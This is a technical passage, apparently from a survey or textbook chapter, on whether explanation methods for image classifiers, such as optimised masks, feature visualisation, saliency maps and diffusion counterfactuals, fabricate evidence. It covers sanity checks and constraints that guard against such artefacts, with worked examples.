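The linear classifier from earlier shows why this is so easy. Suppose that an absent class has 3,072 weights of +0.05 or −0.05, and that the photograph's colour values lie 0.25 away from grey on average. If the picture has nothing to do with the class, about half of these values raise its score and half lower it, so the whole photograph scores about the same as plain grey. But a mask can restore only the values that help:

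$$1536 \times 0.05 \times 0.25 = 19.2$$

Every restored value comes from the photograph, yet the score rises by 19.2, almost five times what the cat photograph scored for "cat".

Deep networks also extrapolate badly in regions without training data, as Freiesleben noted. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier that has only two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and gets every ordinary point right. Setting $y$ to zero moves the points into an empty region, where the boundary between the two classes is somewhat arbitrary, and accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. The drop comes from the arbitrary part of the boundary, but it makes $y$ look like the key feature. Half-grey photographs also lie in such a region, and an optimiser can search it for whatever scores best.

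Wagner and colleagues also ran the test on a completely black image, which, unlike the photographs, could not contain faint traces of the target class for the search to collect. The neutral colour in their method is grey, so a mask over a black image can produce a picture by setting each colour value anywhere between grey and black. They searched for 998 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, leaving out the two that the network assigned to the black image and the starting image. The search again found "evidence" for all of them.

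| Network | Photographs, no defence | Photographs, with defence | Black image, no defence | Black image, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The undefended results show that an unconstrained search can fabricate evidence for practically any class, so a high score for the finished image doesn't indicate that the photograph contained that evidence. When the class is present, the search can also use real evidence, so what it finds isn't necessarily all artefact. The test also doesn't show what the fabricated patterns are. They may be patterns that only this network responds to, or they may be non-robust features that real photographs of limousines also contain. In the second case, the search has put a feature the classifier does use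 into a picture where it doesn't belong.

Fabricated evidence can also appear in the explanation of a class that is present in the image. For the photograph of the agama, the undefended search for "agama" returned a much sparser image than the defended one. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the undefended search added structures of its own, which let it reach a high score while showing less of the lizard. This is a problem because people who use these methods usually take a small explanation to be a good one.

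### The defence and what it costs

The defence in the table rests on a simple rule. A neuron may be active in the explanation only if it was active in the original photograph, and no more strongly than it was there. Most neurons in these networks have activations of zero or more, so for neuron $i$ the rule is

$$0 \le h_i(e) \le h_i(x)$$

where $h_i(x)$ is its activation on the photograph and $h_i(e)$ its activation on the explanation. Each neuron in a convolutional layer looks at one place in the image, so the rule covers position as well. If neurons stand for features such as edges and parts of objects, the explanation can contain only features that the photograph has in the same place.

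Wagner and colleagues enforce this rule by filtering the gradients that guide the search. Enforcing it directly would change the network they want to explain, whereas the filter leaves the computation of its scores unchanged. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on the photograph. While its activation on the explanation is 1.4, the gradient passes through it as usual. If the activation reaches 2.3, the filter sets that gradient to zero, so it no longer guides the search to increase the score through this neuron. A neuron that was silent on the photograph never passes on a gradient.

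With this filter, the search produced the absent class for two of the 1,000 photographs on VGG16 and for none on the other three networks. Confidence was low in both cases, and Wagner and colleagues assume that the two photographs did contain some evidence for the class. That is plausible, but the gradient filter could also have let a weak artefact through. With the black image, the search still produced one of 998 classes on VGG16 and one on AlexNet.

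A method that always returned a grey image would do even better on this test, so a good method needs more than a low rate of fabrication. The defended search did return a recognisable agama when asked for one, but people judged that by eye. The defence restricts only which neurons the explanation may activate. The explanation can still combine permitted neurons in ways that no photograph does, and it can keep a feature that is present but that the classifier doesn't need. The defence therefore makes fabrication much harder, but it doesn't establish that the classifier uses the features shown.

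The defence also needs the activations and gradients of nearly every layer, so someone with only query access cannot use it. They can still run the absent-class test, which requires only a target class and the scores. Other defences smooth the mask or keep the search among realistic images. Wagner and colleagues wanted to avoid smoothing because it blurs fine detail and adds settings that have to be tuned. Their defence has no settings, but it depends on the network having informative neurons between the pixels and the scores. The linear classifier has no such neurons, so the defence would have no effect on the 19.2 points the search adds.

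### Comparing activity inside the network

Tests with an absent class are easy to judge because the correct output is an empty image. Feature visualization is supposed to produce an image, so it has no such correct output to check against. Geirhos and colleagues therefore looked at what happens inside the network. Their theorems show only that a visualization could mislead, but this experiment, published in 2024, examined an ordinary network that nobody had tampered with.

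Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate partly the same units in the network. If a synthetic image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of those units too. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1 with visualisations of units in the last layer, where each unit corresponds to one known class. For each layer, they compared the activations from two images by rank correlation, which is 1 if the units have the same order from weakest to strongest and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

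A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because any two images have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues put the results on a scale with two reference points. If $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of one class, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ the average between visualizations and photographs of the same class, the position on the scale is

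$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

A visualization of a cat scores 1 if it resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. Suppose cat photographs correlate at 0.40 with each other and at 0.30 with photographs of other things. A visualization that correlates with cat photographs at 0.31 would then score 0.1.

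The visualizations' similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then increased in the last third. Some increase is unavoidable because the search maximises a unit in the final layer, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations late in the network can come from different routes through the earlier layers. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

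Geirhos and colleagues tested only ten random classes, with ten visualizations each, and compared only a sample of the possible pairs. Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sublayers, the largest with 802,816 values, and they estimate that comparing all classes on the validation images would take about 1,800 years. Their scale magnifies small differences where its two reference points are close together. They left out layers where the gap was less than 0.01, but in a layer just above that limit, a shift of 0.005 in the raw correlation can move the result by almost half the scale.

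The correlation also includes every unit in a layer, even those irrelevant to the class. Photographs of the same class often share backgrounds and lighting, which raises $\rho_{\text{same}}$. A visualization that showed only the decisive features of a cat, without a sofa behind it, would score below 1 and still be a good explanation. Values near 0 are harder to explain this way, because researchers commonly describe the middle and later layers as responding to parts of objects and to complex concepts, and a useful picture of a cat should share at least those with real cats.

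Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that an image can get a very high class score by a route through the network that photographs of the class don't normally take. What we learn from such an image may therefore not apply to photographs. The result is an average for one method on one network, so it doesn't show that every visualization is an artefact. A visualization could share the few units that matter with photographs and still differ from them in thousands of others.

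A visualization would have to pass this test to be trusted, but passing would not be enough. Geirhos and colleagues compare the test to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but cannot rule out problems that a blood test would find. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly pass automatically, because they are photographs and the network processes them as such. However, models can be built for which even these photographs, like other explanations, are misleading. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

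### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A method can also fail in the opposite way, by returning much the same picture whatever the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any classifier. Anyone who expects the classifier to rely on the bird in an image may well take an outline of the bird as confirmation.

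The parameter randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues compares the saliency map for a trained network with the map for the same network after random numbers have replaced its weights. If the maps stay similar, the saliency method cannot be showing what the network learned. They reset the layers in two ways. The cascading version starts with the layer nearest the scores and works down until no trained weights remain. The independent version resets one layer at a time and leaves the others as they were. They ran the test on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs and on smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

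Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, even for a network with only random weights. This method follows the gradient back through the network but discards the negative parts at each layer, which gives much cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

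A second test trains networks on randomly shuffled labels, so there is no real link between image and label to learn. Adebayo and colleagues did this with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, training until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. On new images these networks did no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, and someone who saw only the resulting picture might have accepted it as an explanation.

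A very small network shows where such outlines can come from. It applies a single 3 by 3 filter $w$ at every position, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of its output at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions with a positive result and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of sky, $a$ is the same at all nine positions, so the gradient is the same for every pixel. At the edge of a wing, some neighbours are active and others are not, so the gradient takes a different value. The map therefore shows the outline of the bird even if $w$ is random.

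Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, which preserves the image's shape. The background of an MNIST digit is all zeros, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the map always has the shape of the digit. Integrated Gradients behaves much like this product. On Inception v3, its maps still showed the bird after Adebayo and colleagues had reset several blocks of layers, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, became random almost at once. The method therefore looks good only if the comparison includes the sign of each importance as well as its size.

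### Disputes about the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have determined some of these results. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may well do so too, so even a perfect method could return similar maps for both.

To separate the two, they created tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something conspicuous. In one, each image combined two small ImageNet pictures, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 network on these pairs until its accuracy reached about 77 per cent. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso, while for a random ResNet18 it highlighted both pictures. On tasks like this, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients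 did equally well.

This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. The result is less helpful in practice, because many photographs have one main object in the middle, and for those you still can't tell from a clean Guided Backpropagation outline whether the network learned anything about the object. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if nearly every method passes the test once the task is suitable, passing is little help in deciding which method is better.

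Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two other objections. The first concerns SSIM, a common index of how similar two images are, which Adebayo and colleagues used alongside rank correlation. SSIM compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity, so a method that returned random dots would pass with an excellent score. Ranking methods by this score therefore favours noisy ones. Gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, which may be partly why they do so well.

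Their second objection is that resetting the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. The network computes $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers and $g$ for the upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no choice of weights in $g$ can make the score depend on it. A faithful map has to show the lake as irrelevant before and after the reset, so the two maps should agree there. Binder and colleagues observed this on VGG-16 when they randomised everything above layer 12. The maps still highlighted the outline of a fish but not lakes or grass.

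Resetting a single layer of ResNet-34 to random weights left its scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original scores. ResNets have connections that copy activations past a layer, so randomizing one layer may change the output little. If the classifier has hardly changed, its explanation shouldn't change much either.

These objections are reasons not to rank methods with the test or read much into partial resets. They are a weaker defence of a map that stays the same when every weight is random, since $\phi$ is then random too. Binder and colleagues themselves accept that a good explanation should depend on the model's weights.

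### Vision transformers and mask methods

Researchers have since applied the test to vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and let the patches exchange information. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) introduced a method that shows which patches matter at each stage of the network, and reports that resetting the attention layers of the transformer DeiT-small from the top down destroyed the method's maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) obtained low similarity for HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result does not establish this, because random dots would have changed as well. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, for much the same reason.

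The choice of similarity measure matters for transformers too. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all weights of a vision transformer and compared the explanation maps from before and after. The transformer's built-in explanation barely changed by cosine similarity, with a value of 0.963. A value of 1 means that two maps are proportional. But the new ranking of patches correlated negatively with the original, and the two rankings shared only 10.9 per cent of their top tenth of patches, where chance would give 10 per cent. RISE also had a cosine close to 1, although its ranking deteriorated too.

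The bird shows how this can happen. RISE gave its four segments the values 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. Suppose that a random network gives all four a value of 0.5, so that its map contains no information. The cosine similarity of the two maps is

$$\frac{0.5 \times (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7)}{\sqrt{0.9^2+0.9^2+0.7^2+0.7^2}\;\times\sqrt{4 \times 0.5^2}} \approx 0.99$$

All the values are positive and differ only slightly, so the cosine mostly measures what any two RISE maps have in common. It therefore doesn't show that RISE ignores the model.

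*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the problems Binder and colleagues found, and compares rankings and local outlines instead. On a fully randomised ResNet-50, LIME correctly gave every superpixel the same importance, because the network's output no longer depended on which ones were visible. A constant map has no ranking to compare, so the similarity counts as 0 by convention.

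The choice of layers to reset also matters. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten chosen at random, while *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such tests, lists versions that go from the top down, from the bottom up or one layer at a time. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tried all three on a method that hides random parts of an image to explain how close a network places it to another image, such as a bee to a fly. When only one layer was reset to random values, the rank correlation with the original map ranged from 0.10 to 0.92, depending on the layer. A correlation of 0.92 could mean that the method missed a change in the network, or that the network had hardly changed. Comparing the network's outputs before and after the reset would help show which.

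For a method that searches, though, even a clean pass would be no evidence against artefacts, because an artefact depends on the weights as much as a real feature does. In the linear example, the mask that gained 19.2 points kept exactly the colour values that had the same sign as their weights. With new random weights, the search would keep a different half of the values, and the two masks would agree no more often than chance. The undefended search would therefore pass the randomisation test easily, even though it finds a limousine in every photograph.

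## Experiments that constrain the search

Wagner and colleagues limited which neurons their search could activate, which kept it from creating limousines that were not in the image. Most other defences limit the mask, the content that fills the masked area, or the distance between the original and the altered image. Some replace the classifier with one that is harder to fool. All of them make the results look more sensible. That could be because the search can no longer create artefacts, or because its artefacts now look like ordinary parts of a photograph.

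### Coarse, smooth and jittered masks

Fong and Vedaldi restricted their mask in three ways in 2017. Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, write the restricted search as one objective. For a mask $m$ that is 1 where the image stays, it minimises

$$\lambda_1\|1-m\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_3^3 + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(e_\tau)\big]$$

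where $e_\tau$ is the altered image after a shift of $\tau$ pixels.

The search also limits the mask's resolution, which the formula doesn't show. It sets only 28 by 28 mask values and enlarges them to the size of the image, so each value controls a block of about 8 by 8 pixels. The middle term, called total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. These differences are cubed, so a sudden step from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while four steps of 0.25 add only 0.06 in total. The last term averages the score over random shifts of up to four pixels, so a pattern that fools the classifier in only one exact position has little effect on the average.

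The linear classifier from earlier shows how much restricting the mask can help. An unrestricted mask raised the score of an absent class by 19.2 points. A mask that can only keep or hide whole blocks of 8 by 8 pixels raises it by about 1.1 points, because there are only 16 blocks to choose from and the effects of the 192 colour values in each block mostly cancel. In this case, the restriction removes the artefact by leaving the search too few choices to build one.

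However, a smooth mask loses detail that the classifier may depend on. If a network recognises a harp by its strings, a smooth mask that keeps the strings must also keep the background between them. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* that the pattern a classifier uses often overlaps with irrelevant patterns, and a smooth mask cannot separate the two. You therefore can't tell from such a mask whether the classifier needs the background or the mask was too coarse to leave it out.

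### Masking edges instead of pixels

Kolek and colleagues tried to get the detail back without the artefacts. Their method, ShearletX, describes a photograph as a sum of shearlets, which are short, elongated wave patterns of many sizes, positions and orientations. Each shearlet has a coefficient that says how strongly it is present. The mask acts on these coefficients, and the method then turns the result back into an image. If $S$ stands for the step from image to coefficients, the search maximises

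$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[f_c\big(S^{-1}(m\cdot Sx + (1-m)\cdot u)\big)\Big] - \lambda_1\|m\|_1 - \lambda_2\|S^{-1}(m\cdot Sx)\|_1$$

The noise $u$ replaces the removed coefficients. One penalty keeps the number of shearlets small, and the other removes blurry patches that aren't needed for the classification.

Kolek and colleagues prove that such a mask cannot create new edges. An edge is a place where the image changes abruptly in some direction. Where there is no edge, the coefficients shrink faster than any power of the scale $a$ as the shearlets get finer:

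$$|Sx(a,s,t)| = O(a^N) \quad \text{for every } N$$

Here $s$ is the orientation and $t$ the position. The mask multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, so it cannot increase the coefficient's magnitude. The coefficients therefore still shrink at least as fast, and there is still no edge. A pixel mask, however, can switch from keep to hide in the middle of a smooth sky and create an outline there.

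The proof is about continuous images, whereas a digital photograph has a finest scale. To check what happens in practice, Kolek and colleagues defined a hallucination score:

$$\frac{\text{edge pixels in the explanation that are not in the image}}{\text{edge pixels in the image}}$$

Kolek and colleagues computed the ratio of artificial to real edge pixels for 500 random ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18 classifier. The results appear only as a scatter plot, but the order is clear. Smooth pixel masks scored close to zero, ShearletX scored moderately higher on average, and pixel masks without smoothing scored far higher. At a score of around 0.01, Kolek and colleagues could see very few of the artificial edges. In one example, the unsmoothed mask produced an artificial barn on a photograph of a barn.

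The same experiment shows why people might prefer the wrong mask. Kolek and colleagues also divided the share of the class score each explanation retained by the share of the image's information it retained. The unsmoothed pixel masks came first on one version of this measure. A mask that creates the shape of a barn where the image has none can keep the score for "barn" while retaining very little of the image's information.

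ShearletX needs gradients and took 54 seconds per image on a small network, compared with 12 seconds for a smooth pixel mask. A more basic limitation is that the theorem rules out new edges but not a misleading selection of old ones. The arithmetic is easiest for wavelets, a simpler relative of shearlets that Kolek and colleagues also tested and for which they prove a similar theorem. Suppose that a tenth of the 3,072 wavelet coefficients in the linear example carry all the contrast, in equal shares. A mask that keeps only the ones that help an unrelated class then gains about

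$$307 \times 0.79 \times 0.04 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 5$$

points, where 0.79 is the size of each coefficient and 0.04 the average size of the classifier's weight on it. This is about a quarter of what the pixel mask gained, but still more than the cat photograph scored for "cat".

Kolek and colleagues show two photographs that MobileNetV3 misclassified, a soccer ball as an iron and hangers as a crab. The ShearletX images look a bit like an iron and a crab. The network may have responded to those shapes, or the search may have selected edges that happen to form them. Asking the search for evidence of a class absent from the photograph, as Wagner and colleagues did, would help distinguish these possibilities.

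### Filling the gap with a generated background

Even a reasonable mask can mislead if the masked area is filled unnaturally. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a ResNet-50 scored a photograph of a freight car at 0.832. When LIME greyed out patches of the background and left the car in place, the score fell to 0.003. When the inpainting network DeepFill filled the same patches instead, the score was 0.898.

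Grey patches also bias the classifier towards particular classes. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 partly greyed images from LIME runs on 200 photographs, and ResNet-50 assigned about a fifth of them to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom. When DeepFill filled in the removed regions instead, the predictions were spread almost evenly over many classes. Blurring often removes too little, and even when entire photographs were blurred, the correct class still scored 0.32 on average.

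They then compared grey or blurred fill with DeepFill in sliding occlusion, LIME and an optimised mask. Localisation error is the share of 2,000 ImageNet photographs for which a box drawn from the heatmap did not match the box that people had drawn around the object. To measure stability, they changed the patch size, LIME's random samples or the mask resolution and correlated the resulting heatmaps:

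| Method | Fill | Localisation error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding occlusion | Grey | 41.9% | 0.40 |
| Sliding occlusion | DeepFill | 39.0% | 0.32 |
| LIME, 50 superpixels | Grey | 28.1% | 0.57 |
| LIME, 50 superpixels | DeepFill | 26.6% | 0.67 |
| Optimised mask | Blur | 24.4% | 0.52 |
| Optimised mask | DeepFill | 24.0% | 0.70 |

The inpainter lowered the error every time, but only slightly. A box around the whole picture has an error of about 39 per cent, so sliding occlusion with DeepFill was no better than using no heatmap. The gain for the optimised mask is also smaller than it may seem. Agarwal and Nguyen first added DeepFill to Fong and Vedaldi's original search, which did not make the heatmaps more accurate. They then removed the size penalty, the smoothing and the jitter, and made the search stop once the score reached chance. These changes alone cut the error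 from 29.4 to 24.4 per cent. They kept the coarse 28 by 28 grid, which may account for much of the accuracy in both versions.

As the table shows, however, the inpainter made the pixel rankings from sliding occlusion less stable when the patch size changed. Agarwal and Nguyen also report that LIME was more stable with grey fill than with DeepFill on many pictures of birds and medium-sized objects, while DeepFill helped most with scenes, close-ups and tiny objects. Random noise removed objects more thoroughly than DeepFill did. An Inception-v3 network recognised 92.3 per cent of 1,000 bird photographs. When Agarwal and Nguyen altered only the bird, the network still recognised 26.4 per cent after blurring, 13.3 per cent after grey fill, 8.9 per cent after inpainting and 4.4 per cent after random noise.

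The most worrying failure occurred when DeepFill was given only the bird and had to fill in everything around it, because it put feathers and beaks into the background. A search for the smallest region that preserves the score could then hide most of the bird, since DeepFill would supply new bird parts. The high score would correctly describe the classifier's response to the finished image, but some of the evidence in that image would come from DeepFill. Removing the bird and keeping the background worked much better, since this is close to what DeepFill was trained to do.

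Kolek and colleagues avoided inpainting because the inpainter may restore a deleted part, as LaMa did with the rose hips, and the explanation would then omit that part. They filled the gaps with noise instead, and accepted that the resulting images look nothing like photographs.

Localisation error counts a heatmap as correct if it marks the object, but a classifier that recognises freight cars by their rails should get a heatmap of the rails. Lower error is therefore good evidence that a constraint makes heatmaps look as people expect, but weaker evidence that it makes them more faithful to the classifier.

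### Measuring distance inside the network

A constraint can also come from the classifier's own layers, without a mask or an inpainter. Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, start with an ordinary adversarial attack and add a penalty on how much it changes the activations $h_l$ in the network's layers:

$$\big(M(x')-T\big)^2 + \lambda'\sum_l \|h_l(x')-h_l(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|x'-x\|^2$$

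$M$ is the score of the original class minus the highest other score, so the predicted class changes when $M$ falls below zero. Elliott and colleagues set the target $T$ to −2 and made the penalty on activations 10,000 times as heavy as the penalty on pixels.

A deep network can amplify a tiny change. If each of 14 layers doubled it, the change would become more than 16,000 times as large. Adversarial attacks can exploit this amplification, and the penalty discourages it. Elliott and colleagues use the term "perceptual ball" for the set of images whose total change in activations stays within a fixed limit. Wagner and colleagues' defence blocked new activity altogether, whereas this penalty applies to any change in activity.

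On a VGG19 network, the resulting changes were still invisible to people, but they were concentrated on the object instead of spread over the whole picture. Elliott and colleagues made a heatmap by blurring the size of the change at each pixel. With the best threshold for each method, the localisation error on 2,000 ImageNet photographs was 46 per cent without the penalty on activations and 43 per cent with it. A variant that also multiplied the changes by the gradient reached 41 per cent. These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the layers using half of the test photographs.

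The more surprising result is that unconstrained adversarial noise, once blurred, marked objects about as well as Grad-CAM, an established explanation method. The noise had an error of 46 per cent, and Grad-CAM had an error of 48 per cent in the same test. At least some of the noise must therefore be related to what is in the picture.

Elliott and colleagues also replaced the network's trained layers with random ones, starting from the top. The changes spread from the main object to other objects and textured areas, and had mostly disappeared by the time the randomization reached the lower layers. This shows that the heatmap depends on what the network has learned. But people can't see the changes themselves, so they learn only where the score is sensitive, not what it is sensitive to. The changes therefore support the description claim no better than ordinary adversarial noise does.

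### Classifiers trained to resist attacks

Another approach leaves the search alone and changes the classifier. Adversarial training looks for the worst small change to each training image and teaches the network to classify the changed image correctly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Counterfactual images for such a robust classifier tend to contain changes that people can recognise.

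The linear classifier suggests one reason. An attacker who can change every colour value by up to 8/255 can shift cats and non-cats towards each other by that amount. A colour value therefore helps in the worst case only if its average differs between the two classes by more than 16/255. Training against this attacker removes the weights on values with smaller differences. If 200 of the 3,072 weights remain, each still of size 0.05, the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.3 points instead of 4.8. Lowering a score of 4 to zero then requires changing those 200 values by 0.4 on average, which is easy to see.

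This explains the size and location of the changes, but it does not show that people will recognize them as anything. For that, the strong differences between the classes must also be ones that people use, such as ears or stripes. That is plausible for photographs, because people chose the labels by looking at the images. Elliott and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that the gradients of robust classifiers naturally line up with what people perceive.

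*CounterFlow* (2026) trains a network to turn images of one class into images of another, and compares the results for several CIFAR-10 classifiers. With a robust classifier, only 83.5 per cent of the images reached the target class, but the distance (FID) between the counterfactuals and real images of that class was lower than with any other classifier, at 55.7. The paper's explanation is that small changes no longer suffice, so any image that reaches the target class must have changed on a large scale. The other 16.5 per cent stayed in their original class, which can only have increased the distance. The result fits the linear account, but it is indirect evidence about the cause because FID does not measure which features changed.

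An explanation of a robust classifier does not carry over to a standard one. In the linear example, robust training removed 2,872 weights, the ones that an attack on the standard classifier exploits most easily. The robust classifier identifies cats by 200 strong contrasts, whereas most of the standard classifier's score comes from faint patterns that the robust one ignores.

Some methods change the classifier even more. Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers*, train a classifier and a generator of counterfactuals against each other, and the classifier also has to detect generated images. This training made the classifier more resistant to attacks, but the ResNet18 version detected worm damage in apples with 83.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.2 per cent after ordinary training. Oueslati,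 Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build the classifier into the diffusion model itself, because separate classifiers are fragile on noisy images, and let the user switch named concepts on and off. In both cases the images explain the new classifier, so they are useful to people who intend to deploy it but not to people who want to explain a classifier they already have.

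In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) try to explain non-robust classifiers without using a robust one. They use a saliency method to find the region to change, then change it with an adversarial attack combined with a diffusion model. This tests the classifier being explained, but the counterfactual can differ from the photograph only in the region the saliency map selects, even if the map is wrong.

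*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise. Its method, SCE, trains a smoother copy of the classifier to reproduce the original's answers, partly on adversarial images. The search follows the copy's gradients but stops only when the original classifier changes its answer, so the response claim holds for the original. The search still tries the copy's learned features first, so SCE may miss faint patterns that only the original uses.

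### Does the picture come from the generator or the classifier?

Diffusion models constrain the search most, because nearly everything they produce looks like a photograph. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises the main objection, that a counterfactual may reflect the generator's tendencies as well as the classifier. A very realistic image may even hide the evidence that the classifier responds to.

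The smile detector from earlier, which responds to bright pixels below the nose, illustrates the problem. A white smear there would explain the detector well. But a diffusion model has learned that bright pixels below a nose are usually teeth, so it turns the smear into a smile, perhaps with raised cheeks and narrowed eyes. The detector changes its answer and the portrait looks excellent, so people conclude that the detector recognises smiles, even though the diffusion model supplied everything except the brightness.

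Bender and colleagues also point out that, even among realistic images, a classifier's score has small, erratic variations that don't represent its general behaviour. A search that accepts the first realistic image the classifier assigns to a new class may therefore have found an adversarial example that looks like a photograph. They prefer a low-quality counterfactual that correctly shows the features used to a high-quality one that doesn't.

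Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, tested for such hidden adversarial examples. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on two datasets, each with a planted shortcut. In one, the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness agreed with the label in 98 per cent of the training images. In the other, the task was to recognise blond hair, and sex predicted the label equally well. They then trained a second network from scratch to imitate each classifier, and counted an edit as a success only if it changed both networks' answers. Both networks received the same edited image, including everything the generator had put into it.

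If an edit works only because of the first network's particular weights, the second should not be fooled. The table shows how often edits succeeded with both networks. It also shows a gain from retraining, discussed below:

| Method | Squares: both changed | Squares: gain | Blond: both changed | Blond: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 6.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 18.3% |
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 19.9% |
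| FastDiME | 6.5% | 8.8% | 12.0% | −5.6% |
| SCE | 36.0% | 88.8% | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| DiDAE | 17.5% | 82.6% | 42.0% | 20.4% |

FastDiME is a faster variant of DiME. Bender and Morik introduce DiDAE, which edits the internal representation of a large pretrained model and then uses a diffusion model to turn the edited representation back into an image.

The low figures for the first three methods suggest that a diffusion model often fails to keep adversarial patterns out. They don't prove it, because an edit that never changed the first classifier's answer also counts as a failure. The comparison probably also favours SCE, which follows the gradients of one imitation and is tested on another. Two networks can legitimately rely on different patterns, as Carter and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks did, so an edit that fails on the second network may still show a feature that the first one uses. Training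 the second network to imitate the first makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The gain is more direct evidence for the use claim. A teacher, either a person or a program, checks whether the feature that should matter has changed in each counterfactual. For example, if the hair stayed the same but the classifier changed its answer, the image goes back into the training data with its old label. The gain is the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that retraining closes on test images where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. On the squares, SCE's images closed 88.8 per cent of the gap, so they must have exposed something the classifier relied on, while ACE's closed none of it. But on the portraits, SCE gained only 23.4 per cent and ACE 19.9, even though ACE's edits changed both networks' answers much less often. Passing the two-network test therefore seems a poor guide to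 how useful an edit is for correcting a classifier.

The two-network test also can't detect additions by the generator. If a diffusion model adds make-up whenever it makes hair blond, both networks may well classify the picture as blond, and the make-up will still look like part of the explanation. One could test for this by using the same generator to produce counterfactuals for a classifier with random weights. Any make-up that still appeared would have to come from the generator. Elliott and colleagues ran this kind of check, but their method has no generator. *CounterFlow* varied the classifier, but it measured how realistic the images were and how many changed class, not which features were altered.

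Other constraints can, by design, hide a feature the classifier uses. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the features that determine the label from those that merely accompany it, and penalises changes to the accompanying ones. For a traffic sign, the method favours changing the writing over changing the shape. Yet the paper acknowledges that the classifier may rely on accompanying features. If the classifier does recognise stop signs by their shape, the method is built to avoid showing it, which makes the result a worse explanation of the classifier, even if it is better advice about traffic signs.

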